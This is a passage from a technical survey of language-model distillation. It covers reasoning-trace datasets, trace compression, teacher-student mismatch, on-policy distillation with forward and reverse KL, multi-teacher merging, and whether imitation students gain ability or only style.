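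*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some evidence from Qwen2.5-32B, the same base model that DeepSeek used. It reports that a version trained with DAPO, a later reinforcement learning recipe, averaged 93.6% on three maths tests and beat a distilled version. But these tests were easier than AIME, which leaves less room for the methods to differ. DeepSeek's own two models, for example, were less than three points apart on MATH-500.

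DeepSeek's result of 72.6% against 47.0% therefore shows that training on traces beat one early reinforcement learning recipe, but it is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Training on traces still takes much less compute when a strong teacher already exists. Developers can also combine the two methods, as Mistral did when it got its best average by training on traces first and then using reinforcement learning.

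### Building a dataset of traces

DeepSeek released its students but not the 800,000 samples, so other groups had to work out their own recipes. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt in *OpenThoughts*, running more than 1,000 experiments. For each one, they built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it, and averaged the student's scores on eight tests of maths, code and science. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces, except when they were comparing teachers. They varied one step of the recipe at a time, keeping the best choice before moving on to the next.

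The source of the questions made a large difference. The student averaged 38.8 over the eight tests with the best source of coding questions and 21.6 with the worst, although the same teacher answered both sets. Whether people had written the questions mattered less. Of the two best sources for maths, a language model generated one (58.8 on the maths tests) and people wrote the other (58.5).

The student's average score fell as Guha and colleagues combined more sources of coding questions, from 41.3 with the best two sources to 38.6 with the best four and 36.4 with the best 16. They conclude that quality matters more than variety, but the experiment can't fully separate the two because they added sources in order of quality, so every larger mixture also contained worse questions.

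Choosing harder questions within a source helped. For code, GPT-4o-mini rated the difficulty of each question, and the researchers kept the hardest. For maths and science, a model answered every question, and they kept the questions with the longest answers. For maths and code, they report gains of 4% to 6% over choosing questions at random.

They also varied the number of traces per question while keeping the total at 31,600. With 16 traces per question, the set has only about 2,000 different questions, but students trained on it did about as well as those trained on one trace for each of many more questions. In science, for example, the averages after removing duplicate questions were 36.2 and 35.0. This makes it much easier to build a large dataset, because good questions are harder to find than extra answers. In 2022, Ho and colleagues had seen a similar benefit from several explanations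 per question.

The final dataset has 1.2 million examples and uses QwQ-32B as the teacher because it produced better students than R1 did. A 7B model trained on this dataset averaged 55.3 over 12 tests, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's 7B student. Part of this lead may come from how the researchers ran the tests. On GPQA Diamond, they report 53.7% for their own student and 33.2% for DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek reports 49.1% for its student.

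### Keeping traces with wrong answers

DeepSeek discarded traces with wrong answers, as researchers had done in 2022. Guha and colleagues found no benefit from discarding them. They generated 63,200 answers to maths questions. A student trained on 31,600 answers that passed a GPT model's check scored 61.4 on the maths tests, while one trained on 31,600 picked at random scored 64.8. For code and science, the best filters did about as well as using everything, so the final dataset includes wrong traces too.

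This is surprising, because Ho and colleagues had found that, for the same number of examples, students did better when trained only on sound explanations. A likely reason is that the teacher fails most often on hard questions, so keeping only correct answers leaves an easier set, and these students benefited from hard questions. A long trace with a wrong answer can also contain many sound steps, and the model checking the answers may have rejected some good ones. The experiments don't separate these explanations. The result also depends on the teacher being usually right, as R1 was, and doesn't show how a student trained mostly on errors would perform.

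### What a thousand examples can do

Some groups instead used very little data. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, selected 1,000 questions for difficulty, variety and quality, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on one trace for each. The model scored 50% on AIME 2024. They raised this to 57% with budget forcing, in which a program added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to end its reasoning, so that it would continue. The same method can also cut the reasoning short. The first traces came from a Gemini model, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a later version, s1.1, used traces from DeepSeek-R1.

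*LIMO* (2025) proposes an explanation for results like this, which is that a model already has the knowledge it needs from pretraining, and a few hundred good examples are enough to get it to use that knowledge at length. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise interprets the s1 result as evidence that the ability to reason is latent in the pretrained weights. A thousand examples can't contain much of the mathematics that AIME requires.

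The student seems to learn a way of working from so few examples. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a student on fewer than 920 examples, and it outperformed both the base model and versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. Their student used many more logical connectives and human-sounding expressions. It also tried different approaches more often and commented more on its own progress.

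But more data helps a good deal, and it should help little if the student already had all of the ability. DeepSeek's 32B student trained on 800 times as many examples as s1 and scored 72.6% on AIME, about 16 points more than s1 with budget forcing. The two students started from different versions of Qwen2.5-32B and had different teachers, so dataset size may not explain the whole gap. In better-controlled experiments by Guha and colleagues, the student's scores rose steadily as the dataset grew from 316 to 31,600 examples. The larger sets could be teaching new skills or just making the student use its existing ones more reliably. A more direct test is to count how many problems a model can solve at least once in many attempts, before and after training.

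How well a small dataset works also depends on the base model's pretraining data. Web text now includes a lot of writing by other models, and DeepSeek says its own pretraining data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, which it had not added on purpose. To test whether long reasoning requires exposure to such text, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning model. Its AIME 2024 score reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. So a model can develop long reasoning without having been trained on reasoning traces, but this experiment doesn't show that 1,000 examples would have been enough.

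### Which parts of a trace matter

Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling the Essence*, divided each training example into prompt, trace and answer, and varied which parts counted in the loss. They trained Qwen3 base models with larger Qwen3 models as teachers, using a mixture of soft and hard labels, and tested the students on AIME. The students did about equally well whenever the loss included the trace, and much worse when it included only the answer or only the prompt and answer. The answer adds little because the trace nearly always contains it. GPT-5.1 compared the trace with the answer in 200 examples, and the final answers matched in all but one.

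In a second experiment, they cut off the end of every example, so the student never saw it. Training on the first half kept about 91% of full performance on average, with a range of 75% to 99% depending on the data and models. It also halved both the computation and the training time. Training on the second half gave clearly worse results. In a typical example, the correct answer first appears near the middle, and much of what follows is checking and restating. The shortened examples rarely include a finished answer, so the student must already be able to write one.

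These traces were short, because Chen and colleagues left out every example of 4,000 tokens or more. The average maths sample in DeepSeek's data has over 6,000 tokens. The right idea might come later in longer traces. The two smallest students, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, gained little from traces of any length.

Another way to save tokens is to have a model shorten each trace. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) started with about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B. They had two other models shorten the traces while keeping the essential steps, which cut them to 8.6–21% of their original length. The table gives the students' average accuracy when Qwen3.5-397B was the teacher and training updated all of the students' weights.

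| Student | Full traces | Shortened by Llama 70B | Shortened by Ministral 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 53.2 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 66.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.6 | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 81.5 | 76.9 | 75.4 |

Full traces gave the best accuracy in every comparison. Across both teachers and two training methods, students trained on shortened traces scored 2 to 9 points lower, but training was 2 to 7.6 times as fast and the students' own reasoning was 3 to 19 times shorter. Traces from gpt-oss-120B were already about half as long as the other teacher's. Shortening them removed a smaller share of the text but reduced accuracy more for most students, probably because they contained less unnecessary text.

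Griot and colleagues also cut full traces off at the length of the shortest rewritten ones. This usually worked worse than rewriting for the smaller students, and the results were mixed for the larger ones. Removing the reasoning was much worse. The 9B student got 78.1% at best, and with one training method its score fell to 55.0% and it almost always wrote until it reached the length limit.

Neither study shows that the false starts themselves are valuable. A model that shortens a trace to a tenth of its length removes false starts, but it also merges or drops steps that the student may need. An experiment to test their value would have to remove only the false starts.

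### Traces at equal cost

Long traces cost more at every stage, because the teacher has to write them, the student has to train on them, and the student then writes at similar length for every user. Boizard and colleagues put traces at 5 to 20 times the length of ordinary answers and asked whether the money would be better spent on a larger student. Their teacher, Qwen3-235B, can reason at length or answer directly, so they had it respond to each prompt both ways. The ordinary answers were therefore full responses from the same model, with more than the final result. They trained Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on each version and tested them on 18 benchmarks.

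At equal size, traces usually won, as these averages for students trained on 1.3 million general examples show:

| Student size | Open maths questions, ordinary answers | Open maths questions, traces | General multiple choice, ordinary answers | General multiple choice, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
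| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

For the same amount of computation, training on ordinary answers gave the best or nearly the best results in most settings. On general multiple-choice questions, for instance, a 7B student trained on ordinary answers did about as well as a 3B student trained on traces, with a fifth of the training computation. Small students' wrong responses were 1.5 to 2 times as long as their correct ones, often because the student explored dead ends or restated the problem.

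Traces worked best on open-ended questions, for students of 7B and above. This held for maths and for other fields such as law and physics, so the form of the question mattered more than the subject. The paper is inconsistent about how clear the advantage was. It says in one place that no student trained on traces matched an ordinary one trained with the same compute, and in another that traces made better use of both training and inference compute from 7B upwards.

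The comparison is difficult partly because the study has no large enough student trained on ordinary answers. By the study's figures, training a 1.5B student on traces costs 1.6 times as much as training a 7B student on ordinary answers. If cost grows in proportion to size, training a 7B student on traces would cost as much as training a student of about 50B on ordinary answers, and the largest student trained that way in the study was 14B. The conclusion for larger students therefore depends on extrapolating well beyond the data. A developer who needs a model to fit on a small device may prefer traces anyway, because the main limit is then model size rather than training cost.

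Training on a mixture of ordinary answers and reasoning traces can give much of the benefit of training on traces alone. Students trained first on ordinary answers and then on traces got most of the gain in accuracy when traces made up just 25% of the data. When the two were shuffled together, students trained on up to half traces improved at maths and still wrote short answers. Above half, they used long reasoning for everything.

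### Losing the traces again

A student can also stop writing traces if it is trained further on data that lacks them. Companies often adapt a small reasoning model to their own field using questions and answers without reasoning traces. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, tested the effect on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They fine-tuned each model on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no separate trace, and regularly tested it on chemistry, maths and code.

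Early in training, the models often stopped producing complete traces. Measuring only accuracy could miss this, because a model may still give plausible answers without any reasoning. In several cases, the models could still reason well, since their responses with a full trace were as accurate as before, but they produced far fewer of these responses.

The cause is the same loss that taught the models to write traces. If each new example has an empty space where the reasoning should be, the loss trains the model to leave that space empty. Twist and colleagues found that leaving the empty part out of the loss prevented much of the damage. The model could then train on the new answers without learning to skip the reasoning, and no teacher had to write new traces.

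## Matching the teacher to the student

A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. The OpenThoughts team got better students from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, a model about 20 times its size. Lambert describes this as a common problem in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026). He says the OpenThoughts and Olmo projects have had a very hard time updating their recipes to use the strongest models, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model that few would have expected. He gives no figures, but controlled experiments on small students are consistent with his account.

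### Small students and strong teachers

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 competition problems. To compare long and short solutions, they used long reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and short step-by-step solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. To compare teachers of different sizes, they used short solutions from the 3B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The table gives the average scores of the six Qwen students on five maths tests.

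| Student | Short solutions | Long traces | 3B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Students of up to 3 billion parameters did worse when trained on long traces than on short solutions, while all the larger students did better with long traces. The four Llama students showed the same pattern. The evidence on teacher size is weaker. The paper concludes that students of up to 3 billion parameters don't consistently benefit from large teachers, but both 3B students scored slightly higher with the larger teacher. Two of the five tests have only 30 and 40 problems, so one more correct answer can raise the average by half a point or more.

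Mixing two kinds of data worked better than using either alone. The 3B Qwen student scored 45.9 when a fifth of its examples were long traces and the rest were short solutions, and 45.8 when a fifth came from the large teacher and the rest from the small one.

Small students may just need more examples to learn from long traces. DeepSeek trained a 1.5B student on 800,000 samples, more than 100 times as many as Li and colleagues used, and it did very well at maths. Prior knowledge also seems to matter, because training on long traces hurt a 1.5B model specialised in maths much less than it hurt the general 1.5B model. Li and colleagues suspect that small models often know too little about the subject to learn from a strong teacher's reasoning.

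### Can the student finish the solution?

A developer can check whether a student is able to follow a solution before training on it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, gave the student the first part of a correct solution and measured how often it reached the right answer from there. They call this prefix recovery. They revealed 25%, 50% and 75% of each solution and sampled four continuations from each point, so for a student $s$ and a solution $y$ the score is

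$$R_s(y) = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{f \in \{0.25,\,0.5,\,0.75\}}\;\sum_{k=1}^{4} V_{f,k}$$

where $V_{f,k}$ is 1 if continuation $k$ from point $f$ ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise. If a student succeeds once after a quarter of the solution, three times after half and four times after three quarters, its score is 8/12, or 67%.

A correct solution can still be of little use to a particular student. On the same 1,000 correct solutions, average recovery was 71.0% for a 0.6B Qwen3 student, 85.5% for a 1.7B one and 91.9% for a 4B one. The researchers split the solutions into a robust group, which the 0.6B student could usually finish, and a fragile group, which it often couldn't. The 0.6B student averaged 94.0% on the robust group and 48.0% on the fragile one, while the 4B student averaged 99.1% and 84.8%.

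Prefix recovery partly measures general ability, though, because a 4B model could solve some of these problems without any help and the score isn't adjusted for that. *Beyond Imitation* also doesn't compare students trained on high-recovery solutions with students trained on low-recovery ones, which would be the most direct test of whether the measure is useful for choosing data.

### Rewriting traces for the student

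A developer can also rewrite traces to suit the student. In REDIST, which Li and colleagues introduced in *Beyond the Answer*, another model edits the student's own attempts, as the section on explanations described. For each training question, a frozen copy of the student helps choose one of four attempts, and the editor writes four new versions of it. The student then trains on the version that makes the frozen copy most confident in the right answer.

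The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers that were exactly correct after it trained only on questions from MuSiQue.

| Training text | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 |
| The student's correct attempts, unedited | 42.6 | 52.1 |
| Attempts chosen with the frozen copy, unedited | 55.2 | 57.7 |
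| Rewrites by an editor that did not see the attempts | 55.4 | 48.3 |
| Full REDIST | 58.4 | 68.6 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the student scored 20 points lower when the editor wrote without seeing the student's own attempt, even though the editor had the same passages and answers. That score was below the untrained model's. The editor's own skill did not reliably predict the student's score. Gemma4-26B-A4B repaired slightly more failed attempts than Qwen3-14B, but its student scored 62.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 68.6% for Qwen3-14B's student. REDIST led the closest rival method by five points on 2WikiMultiHopQA but by only half a point on MuSiQue. Each test had 1,000 questions, so a difference of two or three points could be chance.

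TraceForge keeps a strong teacher's answers and replaces only its reasoning. Wang removed the reasoning from 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max and trained another Qwen model to reconstruct it from the rest of each conversation. A second model, the critic, was trained to distinguish real reasoning from generated reasoning. Wang then trained the two models against each other for five rounds and used the critic to pick the best of four candidates for each example.

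GPT-6.1-Sol, acting as judge, estimated the probability that each trace was genuine. The average was 0.66 for the real traces, 0.68 for the generated ones, and 0.82 for the ones the critic chose. The critic seems to choose text that is more typical of Qwen than Qwen's own reasoning is.

Wang suspects that the student learns more easily from reasoning in a familiar style, but a familiar style is not enough by itself. A student trained on Qwen3.8-Max's own reasoning and answers increasingly got stuck in loops and scored only 47.0% on HumanEval+ and 24.6% on MBPP+, 21 and 35 points below the student trained on Fable 5's answers with the new reasoning. The new reasoning may differ from Fable 5's in more than style, because the model that wrote it already knew the answer.

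### When the student has to continue its own text

Even with better traces, another mismatch remains between training and use. In training, the student predicts each token after text the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text. If it makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it has to continue from a kind of text that was missing from its training, which makes further mistakes more likely. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

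Small risks add up over a long answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of leading the student into a context unlike those in its training data, the chance that this never happens in 1,000 tokens is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. For 6,000 tokens, roughly the length of an average maths sample in DeepSeek's data, it is about 0.2%. The student can sometimes recover because long traces include corrections, but these correct the teacher's mistakes, and the student may make different ones.

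On-policy distillation deals with this by training the student on its own text:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes the probability it would have given each token.
3. Training makes a token more probable if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less probable if the teacher gave it a lower one.
4. The updated student writes new responses, and the process repeats.

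Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Training on a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and learning only who won. On-policy distillation is like having each of your own moves graded.

One of the lab's examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because they melt. The student, a 4B Qwen3 model, treated it as arithmetic. The teacher gave its lowest scores to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from what the student had already written.

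Two methods from 2023, GKD (Generalized Knowledge Distillation) and MiniLLM, helped establish this approach for language models. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) explains how they differ. GKD can mix the student's text with existing text, and compares the teacher's and student's probabilities separately at each token. In MiniLLM, a token's score also includes the scores of all the tokens after it, so the student can learn that an early choice leads to low scores later. Thinking Machines scored each token alone because including later tokens' scores didn't improve its results.

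The teacher only reads the response, which takes much less computation than writing one. But the developer needs the teacher's probabilities for text that another model wrote, and most closed models don't provide them.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

On-policy distillation usually measures the gap between teacher and student with the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, whereas ordinary training on the teacher's text reduces the forward one. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's, as before, they are

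$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_{k \in V} q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}, \qquad D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_{k \in V} p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The forward divergence weights each token by how often the teacher would write it, and the reverse by how often the student would. For the earlier example, "The soup is", the terms are:

| Next token | Teacher, $q$ | Student, $p$ | Forward term | Reverse term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
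| hot | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.659 | −0.220 |
| good | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.153 | 0.255 |
| cold | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.110 | 0.330 |
| Total | | | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Training can reduce the reverse divergence without using the whole distribution. It can score each token the student writes by the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. This score is +1.10 for "hot", −0.51 for "good" and −1.10 for "cold". The average score over the tokens the student writes is −0.37, which is the negative of the reverse divergence.

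The two totals are close in this example, but they can be far apart. Suppose a student is too narrow and gives "hot" 0.98 and the other two tokens 0.01 each. The forward divergence is 0.96 and the reverse is 0.42. Suppose instead that the student gives 0.2 to a fourth token, "purple", to which the teacher gives only 0.001, and otherwise keeps the teacher's proportions. The forward divergence is 0.22 and the reverse is 0.88. Forward KL mainly penalises a student for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher is likely to write, and reverse KL mainly penalises it for giving too much to tokens the teacher is unlikely to write.

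Reverse KL is also slow to teach the student anything it never writes. Armandpour and colleagues point out that it multiplies the correction to each token's score by the student's own probability for that token. If the student in the soup example gave "hot" a probability of 0.001 and kept the ratio between the other tokens, forward KL would raise the score for "hot" by 0.6 and reverse KL by only 0.007. Developers therefore often train on the teacher's text first. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using off-policy distillation to teach its small models basic reasoning, followed by on-policy distillation.

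Who writes the text and which divergence is used are separate choices, but most comparisons change both at once. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied them independently. They trained 1B Llama students with 8B teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, using the teacher's full probabilities in every case. The best average accuracy was 72% when the student wrote the text and 73% when the teacher did. Forward KL gave 71–73% in all conditions, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and was much more sensitive to the learning rate, which controls how large each update is.

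Text written by the student helped on harder versions of the arithmetic task, but that advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning. Student-written text also did not protect the student's existing abilities. Whoever wrote the text, average scores on unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one.

These results suggest that exposure bias is a smaller problem than the 37% calculation implies, at least when the teacher provides soft labels. On-policy distillation also gives the student more information about each token than ordinary fine-tuning on text does, and some of its gain may come from that.

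*Beyond Imitation* used reverse KL on existing solutions and found that larger students benefited less. On a set of competition problems, the 0.6B student gained 4.3 points, the 1.7B student gained 2.6, the 4B student gained nothing and the 8B student lost a point. However, to save memory, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights in the 4B and 8B students, so size may not explain all of the decline.

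### The cost of training

On-policy distillation is attractive mainly because it takes little compute. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares it with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8B student, which had already been trained on teachers' outputs.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0 | 42.8 | Not reported |
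| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results with a tenth of the GPU hours. That figure presumably excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so only a developer who already has a teacher would get the saving. The report also argues that distillation expanded what the student could do, because the student solved more of the problems at least once in 64 attempts. The share solved rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, but each test has 30 problems, so each gain is one extra problem.

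Thinking Machines ran a similar experiment. Training Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 examples from OpenThoughts brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 prompts, then raised this to 70%. Extrapolating, the lab estimates that reaching 70% by training on more of the teacher's text would have taken about two million examples and 9 to 30 times as much compute as the distillation, depending on whether the teacher's text already existed. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train on the first 400,000 examples. With that included, the lab's figures imply a saving of three to five times.

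Another of the lab's experiments helps explain why distillation can be so much faster than reinforcement learning. The lab trained an 8B model with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy reached its teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70, and it used 50 to 100 times less compute. Reinforcement learning has to find a good strategy by trial and error, with one score for each attempt. In distillation, the student gets a score for every token and only has to learn the strategy its teacher ended up with. Even training on a single maths problem, with 5,120 different attempts at it, brought the student close to the teacher's AIME score.

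### Several specialists, one student

In 2026, many developers began using on-policy distillation to combine several teachers of the student's own size. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models whose training included it. Combining teachers this way deals with a common problem in reinforcement learning, where training a model on code, for example, can undo some of what it learned from maths.

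*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the method Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2-Flash. Developers fine-tune one model on a broad range of tasks, make several copies and train each copy with reinforcement learning in a different field. These copies become the teachers. The student starts from the same fine-tuned model and answers prompts from every field, and the teacher for each field scores its answers. Because the teachers and student start from the same model, they already write in similar ways, which keeps training stable.

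Ma and colleagues tested this on a 30B Qwen3 model with specialists in maths, instruction following and software engineering. In the table, 0 is the student's starting level and 1 is the specialists' level.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| On-policy distillation from all specialists | 0.94 |
| Reinforcement learning on all fields together | 0.88 |
| Adding the specialists' changes to the original weights | 0.86 |
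| Fine-tuning on the specialists' text | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning on one field after another | 0.78 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 0.33 |

Distillation came out slightly ahead. The specialist gained only about nine points on the maths tests, so each point there makes a large difference on this scale. Another 1.5 points in maths would have brought reinforcement learning on all fields level with distillation. On MiMo-V2-Flash itself, which has 309 billion parameters, the combined model beat its specialist teachers on five of seven tests. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) adds that training can combine the teachers' scores with a reward for the finished response, so the student does not learn only from its teachers.

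The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialist models of 250 billion parameters each. The developers swapped each specialist in when its turn came, because all twelve don't fit on the processors together. They say they rejected fine-tuning on the specialists' text because of exposure bias, which they expected to be worst for a model that has to work in every field.

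Other experiments suggest that much of the benefit is available with less compute. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined the weights of five specialists in equal proportions, without further training. All five had been trained from one model that handles both images and text. Combining them raised the average score from 58.1 to 67.6, as much as 200 rounds of distillation starting from the original model did. Fifty rounds of distillation starting from the combined model raised the score to 69.8, compared with an average of 70.9 for the best specialist in each field. Equal averaging did much worse in Ma and colleagues' test, though Chang and colleagues used a modified version that drops some of each specialist's changes at random.

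Chang and colleagues also cite work by Xie and others, who found that well-tuned off-policy distillation matched on-policy distillation for specialists with a common base. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) computes the combined weights directly, layer by layer, from text that the specialists wrote. Its combined model was more accurate on average than either specialist. Neither kind of merging works when the teacher and student differ in size or architecture, so a developer with a large teacher and a small student still has to train the student.

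### Self-distillation

A model can also teach itself if the version acting as teacher has some advantage. For its Composer 2.5 coding model, Cursor put a hint about the desired behaviour into the prompt. According to Hugging Face, the model with the hint then scored tokens that the same model had generated without it, so the student learned to behave that way without needing the hint. Self-Align similarly trained a model to follow principles no longer in its prompt, but in Cursor's method the student writes the training text. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes using on-policy self-distillation to teach a model to reason more briefly, with no loss of performance.

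An earlier version of a model can be a useful teacher when later training has damaged some of its abilities. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents, mixed with ordinary chat. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general chat prompts. IFEval recovered to 83%, and the model kept its new knowledge, scoring 41% on the company questions. GLM-5's developers similarly used an earlier checkpoint to recover abilities that had declined during reinforcement learning.

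Ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own text preserved its behaviour less well. As noted for Self-Instruct, a model trained on its own plain samples shouldn't change on average, but Thinking Machines found that this training made Qwen3-32B worse at following instructions. A possible explanation is that each batch is a small, slightly uneven sample, so it changes the model a little, and the remaining samples then come from an earlier version of the model. In on-policy distillation, the student keeps writing new text and the teacher stays fixed, so training pulls the student back toward the teacher.

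### Where the teacher's scores mislead

A teacher may prefer one token to another, such as "four" to "4", for reasons unrelated to getting the right answer. Armandpour and colleagues, at Apple, measured how often the teacher's preferences help. At points in the student's responses where several next tokens were plausible, they sampled many continuations from each token to estimate its chance of leading to a correct answer. They then compared the correction that would most improve the student's chance of success with the correction that the teacher's scores would produce. Their measure is 1 if the two corrections point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

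The average was only about 0.03 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and values for individual tokens varied enormously. For the student with 0.6 billion parameters, the average was 0.044 in responses that ended in a wrong answer and 0.011 in those that ended in a right one. For the student with 1.7 billion parameters, the figures were 0.058 and 0.001. The teacher's corrections were close to noise when the student was already heading toward the right answer. Armandpour and colleagues suggest giving failed responses more weight in training.

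The best teacher also depended on the student. For the 0.6B student on BoolQ, the best was a self-teacher, the same model with a correct solution in its prompt. It scored 0.047, while the three larger Qwen3 models scored 0.016 to 0.018. For the 1.7B student, the 8B model was the best teacher, at 0.053. The researchers think the smallest student can't learn from a teacher whose preferences are so different from its own, which fits the earlier results on small students and long traces. Showing the self-teacher a wrong solution alongside the right one gave worse results on BoolQ but the best scores on two hard AIME problems.

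These rankings have wide margins of error, about ±0.02 to 0.035 on BoolQ, and the AIME results come from only four problems. Armandpour and colleagues did not train any students, so they can't show how much a higher score would improve accuracy.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) studied complete training runs and found two conditions for success. The teacher and student need compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher needs abilities that the student's training didn't cover. Scoring higher than the student on tests is not enough. A larger model that went through the same training as the student may therefore teach it little, while a model of the student's own size that has had further reinforcement learning can teach it a lot.

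*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a teacher with extra reinforcement learning improved its student even on a set of training problems that the teacher could not solve at all. A stronger teacher with the same training recipe as the student was ineffective even when it could solve every problem. The paper attributes this to the student learning where the teacher is confident and where it is uncertain, and experiments with artificially altered teachers support that explanation.

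## Whether the student gains ability or only style

A student trained on a stronger model's text soon writes like that model. In early 2023, many people in the technology industry took this as a sign that cheap open models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. Alpaca had drawn level with its teacher in a small comparison, and the developers of Vicuna claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues argued that such students had mostly picked up their teacher's style. Their argument has three premises:

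1. A model gets its knowledge and abilities mainly from pretraining.
2. A modest amount of fine-tuning adds almost nothing to them, and mostly changes how the model presents what it already has.
3. Raters mistake confident, well-organised answers for correct ones, so they overlook the lack of progress.

### The ChatGPT imitation experiment

Gudibande and colleagues trained students of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Their broad dataset combined the ShareGPT conversations described earlier with about 27,000 answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

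These ratings soon stopped rising as the researchers added data, but the students' style kept moving towards ChatGPT's:

| Measure | LLaMA, untrained | Student, 20 million tokens | Student, 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
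| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, so its values are roughly the best a student could achieve. The students also produced less toxic text than LLaMA, because they had learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did.

The students' knowledge did not improve in the same way. Natural Questions tests knowledge of facts from Wikipedia. The researchers also trained students on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT wrote in the style of this test.

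| Training data | 7B student | 13B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT data | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted pairs | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The broad data also brought no improvement on tests of general knowledge and code.

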